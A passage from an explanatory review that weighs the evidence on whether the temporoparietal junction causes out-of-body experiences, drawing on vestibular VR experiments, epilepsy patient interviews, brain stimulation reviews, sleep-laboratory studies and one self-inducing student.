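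### Moving the body as well as the view

The stroking experiment did not physically move anyone, so it tested the role of balance only indirectly. In *Out-of-body illusion induced by visual-vestibular stimulation* (2024), Wu, Nakul and colleagues had volunteers lie on their backs on a platform that could rise or fall by 41 cm. Headsets showed them a copy of the real room and a three-dimensional image of their own body. Their view turned over to face the body, then rose to two metres above it. The platform stayed still in one condition, fell in another and rose in a third.

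The falling platform matched the rising view because both movements were in the same direction relative to the body, although they were in opposite directions in the room. A person who hovers face down and rises moves in the direction of their own back, and so does a person who lies face up and sinks.

Wu and her co-authors used the imagined ball again. They tested 37 people with the room visible, then ran a second study of 24 with the surroundings removed, so that only the body could be seen:

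| Platform | Average fall time with the room visible | Average fall time without the room |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 841 ms | 763 ms |
| Falling, matching the view | 845 ms | 703 ms |
| Rising, not matching the view | 803 ms | 773 ms |

With the room visible, volunteers felt higher when the platform fell than when it rose, so the match between movement and view mattered more than the actual direction of movement. Compared with watching the video on a still platform, the mismatched rise lowered self-location, but the matching fall did not significantly raise it (p = 0.115).

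Without the room, the pattern reversed, and volunteers felt lower when the platform fell than when it rose. Reliability-weighted averaging would predict this, because removing the room took away clear visual evidence that the view was rising and so gave the vestibular signals more weight. Volunteers could no longer reliably say which way they were moving, although their height estimates followed the platform.

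In the double-failure model, OBEs result from a conflict between vestibular signals and the visual scene, yet in this experiment a mismatch between the two weakened the illusion. This may be because a different signal was false. The patients' surroundings provided correct visual information about their location, which a false vestibular signal would have had to overcome. In the experiment, the video was false, and a mismatched vestibular signal would have been evidence against it. People seem to accept a false location more easily when several senses support it. Wu and her co-authors made no brain recordings, so their experiment cannot show whether the TPJ is where the signals combine.

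#### Feeling outside the body

With the room visible, volunteers rated how far outside their body they felt, from 0 (completely inside) to 6 (completely outside). The average was 2.94 when the platform was still, 3.18 when it fell and 3.22 when it rose. Movement had a small effect, whether or not it matched the view. Volunteers also felt lighter when the platform fell than when it was still, but movement did not significantly affect feelings of floating or answers to more specific questions about being outside or separate from the body.

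Wu and her co-authors conclude that only the matching movement produced an OBE-like illusion, because it combined a high self-location with greater feelings of disembodiment and lightness. This is a generous reading because no single measure was significantly higher with the matching movement than in both of the other conditions. The scenario also showed participants leaving their body, so some may have given high ratings because they understood the experiment's purpose or were describing the view.

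In the second study, the researchers grouped volunteers by how much they relied on vision, using a test in which people try to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame. The more the frame misleads people, the more they are relying on vision. When the platform fell, the more visually dependent group gave an average rating of 2.15 for feeling outside their body, compared with 0.92 when it was still and 0.69 when it rose. The less dependent group showed no such increase.

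Earlier work had connected this test with the felt direction of view. In *Multisensory Origin of the Subjective First-Person Perspective*, Pfeiffer, Lopez and colleagues (2013) studied the same kinds of conflict between vision, touch and balance. According to Wu's paper, the visually dependent volunteers in that study were more likely to feel that they were looking down. This supports Ionta's explanation of why his volunteers split into two groups. Wu and her co-authors expected the same pattern but found no difference in felt direction between their own groups.

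#### What the imagined ball measures

The falling platform without the room produced the lowest height estimates, but in visually dependent people it also produced the strongest feeling of being outside the body. If a longer fall time meant a stronger OBE, the strongest feeling should have come with the highest height estimates.

The ball task may measure where people feel their *body* is. They imagine dropping the ball from their hands, so their answer depends on where they feel their hands are. *The Sense of 1PP-Location Contributes to Shaping the Perceived Self-location* makes a similar point about the field, in which many researchers define self-location as the felt location of the body. The felt locations of the self and the body coincide in ordinary life but may differ in an OBE, so a person who feels that they are at the ceiling while their body lies in bed could reasonably give either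 height.

Other measures do not always agree either. *Measuring perceived self-location in virtual reality* (Nakul, Orlando-Dessaints and colleagues, 2020) compared the walking test with a task in which 25 volunteers judged their position relative to an approaching virtual ball. The ball task showed a larger shift towards the virtual body. Walking gives people new information about their position, which may have weakened the illusion before the researchers could measure it.

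In these experiments, researchers can reverse the platform, remove the room or delay the strokes and see what changes, which no doctor could do during a spontaneous OBE. But the fall-time estimates changed by less than a tenth of a second, and the platform's movement changed average ratings of feeling outside the body by less than one and a half points, in people who mostly knew where they were. In Wu's first study, real platform movements without video produced a 52 ms difference between rising and falling, so the effects on the ball task are about as large as those of a modest real movement. A single patient's report of being at the ceiling is weaker evidence about the cause, but her experience is much closer to what the TPJ hypothesis is meant to explain.

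### Stimulating the TPJ through the skull

Stimulation from outside the head could combine the advantages of both approaches, because it can disturb the TPJ in healthy people and be compared with a sham condition. Most recent studies use transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current makes brain cells somewhat more or less likely to fire, and is much gentler than the currents that produced OBEs in patients.

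*A causal role for the right angular gyrus in self-location* (2020) combines a focused form of tDCS with a full-body illusion and reports a causal effect. It is the closest published test of the hypothesis in healthy people, but it treats self-location as a form of perspective taking, and the case of the tinnitus patient shows why the two need separate measures.

*The effects of right temporoparietal junction stimulation on embodiment, presence, and performance*, a 2024 study, tested people on a driving task in virtual reality, once with real and once with sham stimulation of the right TPJ. Real stimulation increased their sense of presence in the virtual scene and reduced their sense of ownership. The paper compares this to an artificial OBE. However, a driver can feel more absorbed in a scene without feeling that they have left their body, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-location.

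Much more research concerns the TPJ's role in understanding other people. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Soutschek and Mattes combined 94 papers on how stimulating the TPJ affects social cognition, with 4,073 participants, and found small to moderate effects. These results support a role for the region in social tasks, which may include imagining another person's view, but they do not show whether it determines where people feel they are.

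In *Intact embodiment during perspective-taking in older adults*, Roheger, Mäder and colleagues (2025) found that focused tDCS had no effect on older people's use of their own body when taking another viewpoint. This does not refute the TPJ hypothesis, because the task measured perspective taking and the current may have been too weak to have an effect. Positive results from such tasks have the same limitations and cannot establish the hypothesis either.

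No stimulation study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured self-location itself, but a planned Dutch experiment would. According to its entry in the trial register Onderzoek met mensen, *Out of Touch*, researchers will temporarily disturb the right TPJ and use an out-of-body illusion. Volunteers will mark on a map of the room how far they feel they have moved. The researchers will measure this shift in centimetres and record heart rate after a threat to the virtual body.

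The TPJ hypothesis does not clearly predict whether disturbing the TPJ would make the shift in self-location larger or smaller. If integration at the TPJ normally keeps people located in their bodies, disturbing it should make the shift larger. But the illusion depends on combining what people see with what they feel, so disturbing the same process could make the shift smaller. Either result would suggest that the TPJ affects self-location. To learn how, the researchers would also need to test whether the disturbance changes where people feel they are without the illusion.

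## Cases that point to other brain areas

If OBEs come from a disturbance of the TPJ, epileptic seizures that include OBEs should tend to involve that area. Single case reports are a poor test because doctors write up the patients whose experience or electrode position interests them. Interviews at an ordinary epilepsy clinic are a better test, and they have not shown the expected pattern.

### Seven patients from an epilepsy clinic

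Greyson and colleagues asked each of their 100 patients for an open description of anything they had experienced with a seizure. They then went through a questionnaire about near-death experiences, which includes a question about leaving the body. Seven patients said that they had left theirs during a seizure:

| Patient | What they remembered | How often | Abnormal electrical activity |
|---|---|---|---|
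| Woman, 28 | Floating above her body and watching it | In every seizure of one kind | Both temporal lobes, more on the left; also left of the midline |
| Man, 43 | Flying, and once meeting people from his childhood | Twice | None |
| Man, 26 | A vague sense of seeing himself "from somewhere else" | Could not say | Mainly the left central region |
| Woman, 30 | Rising and looking down at her motionless body | Two or three times | Many areas on both sides, most of all the left frontal and central region |
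| Man, 42 | Watching himself have the seizure while also feeling it | Once | Frontal and temporal regions on both sides, more on the left |
| Woman, 30 | Rising 5 to 10 feet and seeing her body "folded up on itself" | Once | Widespread, with no single focus |
| Woman, 46 | Looking into her own head, and floating among planets and stars | Once | Left temporal lobe |

None of the seven patients with OBEs had abnormal activity mainly over the right TPJ, and the location of their abnormal activity did not differ significantly from that of the other patients. Greyson and his co-authors conclude that OBEs during seizures "are not linked to any one region of the brain".

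Their comparison can't support such a strong conclusion. They sorted the patients' abnormal activity into four groups: temporal lobe, elsewhere, several places and none. A focus at the TPJ could have gone under "temporal lobe" or "elsewhere", so the comparison might have missed a link with the TPJ even in a much larger sample. It also included only six of the OBE patients. None of the six had abnormal activity confined to the right hemisphere, but only 11 of the 80 patients in the comparison group did. If six people were picked at random from those 80, there would be about a 40% chance that none of them had purely right-sided activity.

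The recordings were also made on other occasions, often between seizures, and a discharge recorded at the scalp does not show how far a seizure spreads. In the 30-year-old woman who looked down at her motionless body, the discharges were strongest over the left frontal and central region, but a scan during a seizure pointed to the left temporal region. The 42-year-old man had a metal plate in his skull after a head injury, and the repair pressed slightly on the left parietal side of his brain. Either patient's seizures could have involved the left TPJ.

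None of the seven mentioned an OBE in the open part of the interview. They said afterwards that they had forgotten it or hadn't thought the question covered it. The questionnaire may therefore have led some patients to fit a vague memory to its wording, and Greyson and his co-authors concede that some descriptions were not definitive. But without the questionnaire they would have missed all seven, including the woman who had an OBE in every seizure of one kind, so doctors who don't ask about OBEs evidently can't assume that their patients have none.

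Greyson and colleagues also question whether the patients' OBEs were related to epilepsy. OBEs are about as common in the general population, so some patients could have had an ordinary one and later attributed it to a seizure. But the rates are not quite comparable, because the clinic's 7 per cent includes only OBEs that patients connected with a seizure. One of the seven patients had also had an OBE at an "astral projection workshop", and she described it as quite different from the one she connected with a seizure.

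The 28-year-old woman is the most informative of the seven because her experience came with every seizure of the same kind, about once a month, which coincidence cannot explain. During these seizures she could not speak or move, and she seemed to hover above her body while still feeling what happened to it. If someone brushed against her, she would "snap" back into her body and the seizure would end. This fits the idea that bodily signals help determine self-location, since one extra touch might be enough to restore it. But the seizure may have stopped for another reason, ending the experience with it.

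Her case also fits poorly with a strong version of the TPJ hypothesis, because her discharges were over both temporal lobes and near the midline. It does not refute that version, since she had no electrodes on the brain to show whether her seizures reached the TPJ.

#### Two other groups of seizure patients

Greyson and colleagues cite two earlier studies that seem to conflict. In 1989, Devinsky and colleagues reported that 10 of 158 epilepsy patients had had autoscopic phenomena during or just after a seizure. Nine had OBEs and one saw a double. The experiences occurred with various types of seizure. In 2013, Hoepner and colleagues described five patients with autoscopic phenomena during seizures, four of whom had OBEs. All five had an epileptic focus "at the temporo-parietal junction or its neighboring regions".

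These results are compatible. Hoepner and his co-authors studied people whose OBEs were part of a seizure, whereas many of the Virginia patients recalled a single experience from long ago that may not have been part of one. Hoepner's study is therefore better evidence of where OBEs start when a seizure causes them. But it has only five patients, and the phrase "neighboring regions" could cover much of the temporal and parietal lobes. Like the lesion maps, it also leaves out people with a seizure focus at the TPJ who never have an OBE.

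### Floating without leaving the body

Stimulation of the precuneus gives more exact evidence about location, though not about full OBEs. In 2018 the Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi met a patient whose seizures began in the front (anterior) part of the precuneus. During the seizures, the patient felt that everything was unreal and was not happening to him.

Parvizi and his colleagues then found eight more patients with electrodes in this area. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*, their seizures started elsewhere, so the tissue under the electrodes was more likely to be healthy. *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023) reports that all nine people felt a change in their body or its location when the researchers stimulated particular points in the anterior precuneus. A conference abstract with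 the same title adds that stimulating nearby areas, including the posterior cingulate cortex, had no such effect.

In *Where in the brain is my sense of self?* (Goldman, 2023), Parvizi said that current on the right gave the patients a fairly pleasant feeling of floating, while current on the left gave them a fairly unpleasant feeling of falling. He had no idea why the two sides differed. Three of the eight added patients clearly felt detached from themselves, which Parvizi compared to the effect of psychedelic drugs.

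Parvizi told Goldman that these were not OBEs because nobody saw themselves from above. Only the strict definition of an OBE requires that, but the broad definition also excludes these cases because the patients still felt that they were inside their bodies.

Someone can be wrong about where they are without feeling that they have left their body. A patient who feels that she and her body are floating above the bed is mistaken about her location, but she still feels that she is where her body is. In an OBE, she would feel that she was near the ceiling while her body stayed below. The precuneus results help explain how the brain places the person and the body together in a room, but not how a person comes to feel located somewhere other than the body.

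They also fit the double-failure model quite well, because a vestibular disturbance alone should make people feel that they are moving, but not that they have left their bodies. Christophe Lopez, who studies the vestibular system in France, says in *Scientists have found part of the brain that triggers out of body experiences* (Hamilton, 2023) that the anterior precuneus seems to be a hub for signals from the inner ear.

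The Geneva woman also felt only such movements until the doctors raised the current. Nobody knows whether a stronger current or a slightly different electrode position would have given Parvizi's patients OBEs too. The conference report of an OBE under stimulation of the right precuneus suggests that this can happen in some people. But nine people had strong feelings of floating or detachment without an OBE, so such feelings are not good evidence of one.

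Researchers have sometimes counted other bodily illusions as OBEs. Greyson and colleagues criticise a 2006 report by Schutter and colleagues, who applied magnetic stimulation over a patient's cerebellum. She felt her body falling sideways out of her chair, and the researchers classed this as a kind of OBE, although they did not describe any visual impressions. If she seemed to fall with her body, her experience is closer to those of the precuneus patients. Counting it as an OBE would add the cerebellum to the areas considered responsible for OBEs because of a different illusion.

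The neuroscientist Henrik Ehrsson praised the precuneus study to Scientific American but noted that it relied on what patients said they felt. He suggested adding behavioural tests. His own group had found that the anterior precuneus was active when an illusion made healthy people feel that their real body was no longer part of them. That illusion changes both self-identification and felt location, so it does not show which of the two the precuneus affects.

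### A review of brain stimulation

Dary, Lenggenhager and colleagues (2023), in *Neural bases of the bodily self as revealed by electrical brain stimulation*, looked for every published case in which a current inside the skull had changed how a patient experienced their own body. Their 42 articles date from 1937 to 2022 and cover 4,680 patients, of whom 221 reported such a change. The researchers could assign 280 changes to an area of the brain:

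| Area stimulated | All changes in bodily experience | OBEs |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal lobe | 90 | 2 |
| Cingulate cortex | 60 | 0 |
| Temporal lobe | 54 | 5 |
| Frontal lobe | 39 | 1 |
| Insula | 32 | 1 |
| Occipital lobe | 5 | 1 |

The cingulate cortex is a long strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Its middle part accounted for 50 changes, more than any other area. The inferior parietal lobule (the angular and supramarginal gyri) accounted for 34, and the posterior insula for 21.

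Dary and colleagues classify 163 of 292 changes as disturbances of self-location, but only ten of these were OBEs. In 131, patients felt that their whole body was moving, falling or floating, and in 22 they felt that part of it was moving. A map of all 163 therefore mostly shows where current produces false sensations of movement.

Stimulating the cingulate cortex produced over a third of the whole-body sensations but no OBEs. This could easily be chance, because there were only ten OBEs. If OBEs were spread across the brain in the same proportions as the other changes, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none occurred in the cingulate cortex. The review also lists a change of viewpoint during cingulate stimulation. It does not count this as an OBE, although elsewhere it describes such changes as accompanied by a feeling of being outside the body.

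#### Counts are not rates

The table does not show which area is most likely to respond to stimulation, because Dary and colleagues had no count of how often doctors stimulated each area without effect. The cingulate total also partly reflects what researchers chose to study, since three of the 42 articles covered only the cingulate cortex and supplied 37 of the 221 patients.

The review also claims that only parietal stimulation disturbed all five aspects of bodily experience it considered: self-location, ownership of the body, viewpoint, control over actions, and the body's perceived size and shape. This claim has a similar problem, because only one patient in the review had a disturbance of ownership, a sudden feeling that their left leg was foreign. The claim would have failed if that patient's electrode had been in another lobe.

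OBEs may also be underreported. Dary and her co-authors point out that patients are often reading, naming pictures or moving a hand while the current is on, so the doctors note how well they do the task. Few patients have time to describe where they feel they are. The Virginia clinic shows how easily people leave out an OBE unless somebody asks. Since 2002, doctors who stimulate the TPJ have also had more reason to ask about OBEs than doctors who stimulate the frontal lobe, which would make OBEs seem more specific to the TPJ than they are.

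#### Where the ten OBEs came from

The review includes twice as many OBEs as Nakul and Lopez had found, with a wider spread of sites. The cases include the Geneva woman, the tinnitus patient and the tumour patient, so at least three sites were at the TPJ or in the white matter beneath it. Three others were in the anterior insula, the middle frontal gyrus and the middle occipital gyrus.

The occipital case is the easiest to reconcile with the TPJ hypothesis because the middle occipital gyrus lies just behind the angular gyrus. The frontal case is harder to reconcile, since no reasonable boundary for the TPJ would include the frontal lobe. But the review counts any experience of feeling outside one's body as an OBE, so a patient with an "OBE" may not have looked down from the ceiling. The ten OBEs may also come from fewer than ten people, because one of the studies did not say how many patients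 it had, and Dary and colleagues counted each of its stimulations as a separate case.

The insula case, which Yu, Liu and colleagues published in 2018, is the most important of the three. It is one of only three OBEs in the review with a change of viewpoint, along with those of the Geneva woman and the tumour patient. So one of the three fullest OBEs that doctors have produced with electrical stimulation began outside the TPJ.

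The posterior insula is hard to separate from the TPJ, but the anterior insula lies further forward, so even a broad definition of the TPJ would not cover this electrode. The case therefore counts against the claim that an OBE requires current applied at the TPJ, though the current may still have affected the TPJ indirectly.

The review does support a difference between the hemispheres. Where the side was known, disturbances of self-location made up 78 per cent of the responses on the right and 33 per cent of those on the left. But most of these disturbances were sensations of movement, so the difference is stronger evidence about the sense of motion than about OBEs.

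### When the fault is in the inner ear

Researchers could use inner-ear disorders to distinguish faulty signals from a fault in how the brain combines them. These disorders can make vestibular signals conflict with other signals in someone whose TPJ is healthy. The TPJ might then combine the signals correctly but still produce the wrong self-location because one of them was false.

This explanation differs from one based on a failure of multisensory integration, though either mechanism can lead to the same experience. If the brain weights signals by their reliability, a vestibular error alone has little effect, so inner-ear disease should seldom cause an OBE. It should do so more often when the other signals are weak, for instance when the patient is lying still in the dark.

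In 2018, Lopez and Elzière studied OBEs in patients with dizziness. Dary and colleagues cite their work among studies that relate disturbances of self-location and body image to anxiety, migraine and depersonalisation (a persistent sense of detachment from oneself). These links complicate any comparison between dizzy patients and healthy people. Dizziness might cause OBEs through false signals about movement, or it might make people anxious and detached, which could make OBEs more likely. Migraine can cause dizziness and might also cause OBEs independently of the dizziness.

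The timing of OBEs would help distinguish these explanations. If false signals from the inner ear cause them, OBEs should occur during attacks of vertigo and stop when the ear recovers. If anxiety or a tendency toward detachment causes them, they should also occur between attacks and may continue after the dizziness has gone.

### A network, a spreading disturbance or several causes

OBEs that seem to start outside the TPJ have three main possible explanations. The TPJ may be one part of a network that determines self-location, so that a strong enough disturbance in any part can cause an OBE. Alternatively, the TPJ may be essential, and a seizure or electrical current elsewhere may cause an OBE only by spreading to it. Or OBEs may have several unrelated causes, some of which do not involve the TPJ.

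| Explanation | What should happen at the TPJ when an OBE starts elsewhere? | What should the starting points have in common? |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Its activity may change, but other parts of the network could produce the OBE without it | They belong to the same network |
| Spread to the TPJ | Its activity must change by the time the OBE begins | They all have a route to the TPJ |
| Several causes | In some cases, nothing unusual | Possibly nothing |

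Both seizures and currents could plausibly spread to other brain areas. Greyson and colleagues acknowledge that focal seizures can affect widespread regions and suggest studying networks rather than single foci. Their recordings are therefore compatible with all three explanations.

Wang and colleagues' lesion network mapping linked most sites to the angular gyri, which fits the network and spread explanations equally well. The link is also less surprising than it sounds, because the angular gyrus has strong connections with the precuneus, the hippocampus and several frontal and temporal gyri, according to Dary and colleagues. Many places where damage never causes an OBE must therefore be connected to it too. A convincing test would have to show that the sites where damage does cause OBEs have stronger connections to the angular gyrus than those places do.

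#### Neighbouring sites with different effects

Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for other bodily experiences in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, a preprint from Parvizi's group. It covers 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus of 63 patients, and the group had already published results from a few of these patients. Current caused a simple sensation or movement in part of the body at about 16 per cent of the sites, and a more complex experience, such as floating or detachment, at about 13 per cent. Sites with an effect were often only millimetres from sites with none.

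In 28 of the patients, the researchers also sent single pulses of current into each site and recorded which other areas responded. Sites connected to the posterior insula tended to produce a bodily experience, while neighbouring sites without that connection produced none. This is good evidence that the effect of stimulation depends on an area's connections, not just on the electrode's position. The researchers had discarded any response that occurred during a seizure or a burst of abnormal activity after the current, so seizures are unlikely to explain the pattern.

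Connections with areas other than the posterior insula may also matter. Lyu and colleagues concentrated on the posterior insula partly because more of their patients had electrodes in both it and the cingulate cortex than in any other pair of areas. They also pooled floating and detachment with different experiences, such as a sense of foreboding with a racing heart. Their results support the existence of a network for bodily awareness in general, but do not show that OBEs depend on it.

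In *Neural bases of the bodily self revealed by electrical brain stimulation*, Dary, Lagarde and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11,004 stimulations in 354 epilepsy patients and found 78 that had changed how patients experienced their bodies. The effective sites were in the cingulate cortex, insula, precuneus and several other areas. Across all these experiences, the inferior parietal lobule became less strongly connected with the rest of the brain.

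This lobule overlaps with the TPJ, so the weaker connections are what one would expect if a current elsewhere affects the TPJ or cuts it off from a network. They are harder to explain if the causes are entirely separate. But only 17 of the changes concerned self-location, and the researchers analysed all the experiences together. The weaker connections could also be a side effect of the current, unrelated to what the patients felt.

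#### Which explanation fits best?

The most direct test of spread would be to record from the TPJ during an OBE that starts elsewhere in the brain. If a current in the anterior insula produced an OBE while electrodes across both TPJs recorded nothing unusual, spread could not explain that case. A change at the TPJ would be less conclusive, because both the spread and network explanations allow for it. Researchers would then need to know whether the change came before the experience and whether suppressing it prevented the OBE.

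OBEs caused by stimulating different sites seem more likely to share a mechanism than to have separate causes. If the sites disturbed self-location in unrelated ways, the experiences should differ by site. Instead, the insula patient's viewpoint changed, as did the Geneva woman's and the tumour patient's, while the tinnitus patient kept his normal viewpoint even though his electrodes were close to where the Geneva woman's had been. With only four patients, this is just a hint that an electrode's location does not determine what kind of OBE a person has.

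The wider range of experiences that people call OBEs in surveys more plausibly has several causes. The 28-year-old woman in Virginia watched her body from above during repeated seizures, while the 46-year-old woman once floated among planets and stars and did not mention seeing her body. Both answered yes to the same question about leaving the body, but the second experience could have been closer to a dream. A survey that counts them together may fail to find a common brain area even if every OBE like the younger woman's depends on one.

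## Out-of-body experiences in people without brain disease

Most people who have had an OBE have no brain disease, so a theory based on seizures, tumours and electrical brain stimulation might miss how OBEs usually arise. According to Smith and Messier's *Voluntary Out-of-Body Experience* (2014), Jason Braithwaite and his colleagues in Birmingham surveyed psychologically normal people and found that most spontaneous OBEs came when people were relaxed or on the edge of sleep. Kevin Nelson's team at the University of Kentucky also studied the link between OBEs and the transition between sleep and waking (Medical Xpress, *Out-of-body experiences may be caused by arousal system disturbances in brain*, 2007). A sleep laboratory is therefore a sensible place to study OBEs.

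### Thirty-five volunteers in a sleep laboratory

In *Inducing unusual bodily sensations and out-of-body experiences across the wake-sleep cycle*, Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used meditation and flashes of light to encourage unusual bodily experiences, meaning any illusion about the body and its surroundings, including OBEs, in 35 healthy volunteers. The volunteers had some experience of meditation or of lucid dreaming, in which people know that they are dreaming. According to Techno-Science, they slept two to three hours less than usual the night before and came to the laboratory in the morning, which made it easier to fall asleep there.

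Twenty of the volunteers reported 36 unusual experiences. Nearly two thirds occurred while the volunteers were awake and relaxed. The rest occurred during REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), other stages of sleep or brief awakenings. Some volunteers felt they were falling or spinning, some felt vibrations, and some lost track of their body's shape, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Find Out-of-Body Experiences May Occur Between Sleep And Waking*.

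In ten cases, the volunteer felt outside the body or raised above it. At most ten of the experiences were OBEs, because some of these volunteers may have felt that they floated upwards with their bodies, as the precuneus patients did.

#### The eye-movement signal

Researchers who want to record an OBE need to know when it is happening, but a sleeping person cannot press a button to tell them. Weiler, Casseb and Acunzo, in *Using Eye Movements to Signal the Onset of Self-Induced Out-of-Body Experiences (OBEs)*, describe the same difficulty with people who induce OBEs at will. Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues asked volunteers to look left, right, left, right whenever they noticed something unusual. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive compared with the back, so electrodes beside the eyes register each movement, even when the eyes are closed. The method also works in REM sleep, because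 the eyes can still move while most other muscles are paralysed.

The researchers then interviewed the volunteers in detail and matched their accounts to the marked moments. This is much better than asking people about an experience from years ago. The signals also show that people can feel outside their body without losing control of it. Those who feel they are above the bed can deliberately move the eyes of the body lying in it, much as the tinnitus patient could press a button while he felt he was behind himself.

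However, a volunteer has to notice the experience and remember the instruction to give the signal, so the method misses anyone too deeply asleep to do this. The signal also marks when the volunteer noticed the experience, which may be some time after it began.

#### Mixed signs of sleeping and waking

In scalp recordings of brain activity, slow delta waves dominate during deep sleep, while fast beta and gamma waves are more common when a person is awake and alert. During the unusual experiences, beta and gamma activity increased, and delta and the slightly faster theta activity decreased. Campillo-Ferrer and her colleagues describe this as a reactivation resembling wakefulness, and suggest that the experiences arise in intermediate states with features of both sleep and waking.

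That fits the episodes during sleep well, when some of the processes of waking perception may have resumed while dreaming continued. It fits less clearly for the majority, who were already awake. For them, a shift from slow to fast rhythms could simply mean that they had become more alert than they had been while meditating. Giving the signal might also have had this effect, since it takes attention and intention. Asking volunteers to make the same eye movements when they felt nothing unusual would show how much of the change comes from signalling.

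The results only partly fit the team's earlier hypothesis. In *Out-of-body experiences in relation to lucid dreaming and sleep paralysis*, Campillo-Ferrer, Alcaraz-Sánchez and Demšar (2024) hypothesised that people may be more likely to have sleep-related OBEs if they stay conscious while passing from wakefulness into REM sleep. Most of the 36 experiences came during meditation. A fairer test would examine only OBEs to see whether they cluster at that transition, but it would need far more of them. Herrero, Corfdir and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep*, recorded frequent experiencers overnight and captured only two OBEs.

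There is also no agreed pattern of brain rhythms for recognising an OBE. *Electroencephalographic Signature of Out-of-Body Experiences Induced by Virtual Reality* found that delta activity rose, whereas the sleep-laboratory study found that it fell. The seven volunteers in the virtual reality study saw their viewpoint rise out of a virtual body towards the ceiling. They had a strong sense of floating but only a weak sense of being out of their bodies, so the two studies may have recorded different experiences.

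#### Why the recordings cannot settle the role of the TPJ

The change in rhythms was most pronounced around the temporal regions, at the sides of the head. Although the TPJ is partly in the temporal lobe, this doesn't clearly support the TPJ hypothesis, because different sources in the brain can produce the same pattern at the scalp, so scalp recordings locate activity only roughly. The jaw muscles at the temples also produce electrical activity at beta and gamma frequencies, so it is especially hard to be sure that fast activity recorded there comes from the brain.

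Even a perfect map would not test the TPJ hypothesis, because the analysis combined all the unusual experiences and at least 26 of the 36 were not OBEs. An area that becomes active when people feel vibrations, spin or lose their bodily outline may have no specific role in where they feel they are. The researchers also call this part of the analysis exploratory. A proper test would need to compare OBEs with other bodily illusions in the same state of sleep or waking, with an eye signal in both.

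Braithwaite's work raises a similar problem. *Out-of-body experiences linked to neural instability and biases in body representation* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that he linked OBEs in healthy people to instability in the temporal lobes. Smith and Messier explain that he inferred this instability from questionnaires and perceptual tasks. People who report many kinds of unusual perceptions may well have more excitable brains, but we can't tell from their answers which region of the cortex is responsible.

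### A student who could do it at will

A brain scanner locates activity better than scalp electrodes do, but scanning an OBE requires a participant who can have one on request. Smith and Messier found such a participant by chance. After hearing in class about patients with OBEs, a psychology student said she could do something similar, and seemed surprised that not everyone could. She had discovered the ability in preschool as a way to pass nap time, and still occasionally used it before falling asleep. She was 24 when they scanned her, and a neuroradiologist found nothing structurally wrong with her brain.

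When the researchers said "start", she made herself feel that she was moving above her body, by rocking, spinning or bobbing as if on waves. She kept this up for one to two minutes at a time and then rested. Spinning made her dizzy, and she sometimes had trouble stopping. In a separate run, she imagined doing jumping jacks, which did not give her the same feeling of movement. Smith and Messier compared each activity with rest:

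| Brain area | During the experience | While imagining jumping jacks |
|---|---|---|
| TPJ | More active on the left | More active, more evenly on both sides |
| Supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements | More active | More active |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes | More active on the left | Less active |
| Cerebellum | More active on the left | No reported change |
| Visual cortex | Less active | Less active |

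The first row matters most for the TPJ hypothesis, because the active area lay where the left supramarginal gyrus meets the posterior superior temporal gyrus, within the usual limits of the TPJ. But the TPJ was also active when she imagined an ordinary exercise, so its activity alone does not distinguish feeling displaced from imagining movement. This fits the earlier experiments in which healthy volunteers used the TPJ to imagine themselves in the position typical of an OBE.

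The researchers also didn't directly compare the real experience with the student picturing herself making the same movements above her body without feeling them. This would have been the most useful comparison, because it could have separated the feeling from the mental image. She did picture herself this way in another run, but alternated it only with picturing someone else. The researchers found differences between these two tasks in visual cortex, orbitofrontal cortex and the cerebellum.

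It is doubtful whether she had OBEs. She knew that she was not moving, stayed aware of her real body and felt no particular emotion. For these reasons, Smith and Messier call her experience "extra-corporeal" rather than an OBE, and consider it an unusual form of kinesthetic imagery (imagining how a movement feels). Her own description, "my whole body has moved up", sounds more like the floating of the precuneus patients than like leaving a body.

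The paper is also inconsistent about whether she saw herself above her body. It quotes her denying this, but the results describe her watching herself there. We don't know which is right, so we can't say whether her viewpoint moved, or even whether she had one distinct from her ordinary visual imagination. Her case is good evidence that a healthy person can deliberately produce a vivid feeling of bodily displacement, but we can learn little from it about what makes someone believe the displacement is real.

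### Outside the body without another body

The student felt her whole body moving above the place where she knew it was. Many people who report OBEs feel no second body. Celia Green, whose 1968 collection includes the English patient with the plastered leg, called OBEs with a second body "parasomatic" and those without one "asomatic". About four in five of her cases were asomatic. People in this group may describe themselves as a point in space or as only a place from which they were looking.

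These reports are hard to reconcile with the double-failure model, in which the felt body ends up at the ceiling while the seen body stays in bed, because a person who feels like a point has no felt body at the ceiling. False vestibular signals might move a person's felt location even when the brain has stopped representing a body there, but then neither duplication of the body nor identification with a second body can be an essential step.

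People who report having had "no body" during an out-of-body experience may have had a vague one and paid it no attention. Someone absorbed in a film may similarly not notice their body for an hour, yet would not say they had lost it. Only a question such as "Did you have hands, and did you try to move them?" could distinguish a missing body from an unnoticed one.

Losing the feeling of a body is also different from being outside it. *An encounter with death* compares near-death experiences with experiences on the psychedelic drug DMT. Nineteen of the DMT users, just over half, described losing their body. One felt like "merely pure thought, devoid of bodily sensation", and others said they had dissolved. In the near-death accounts, 12 people described leaving their body and going somewhere else, and all 12 saw their body. A person who feels like a point near the ceiling still has a definite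 location, but someone who has "dissolved" may no longer feel that they are anywhere in particular, so these drug reports provide little evidence about self-location.

Weiler, Moreira-Almeida and Monti (2025), in *Distinguishing out-of-body experiences from lucid dreaming*, propose disembodiment, meaning existing without one's physical body, as the key feature of OBEs. This definition separates OBEs from ordinary dreams, but because it covers both people who have a second body and people who have none, it does not distinguish these two forms. They also review other proposed differences. OBEs often begin with buzzing, vibrations or paralysis, and people may remember the whole transition out of the body, whereas lucid dreamers often realise that they are already in a dream.

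#### What surveys can and cannot establish

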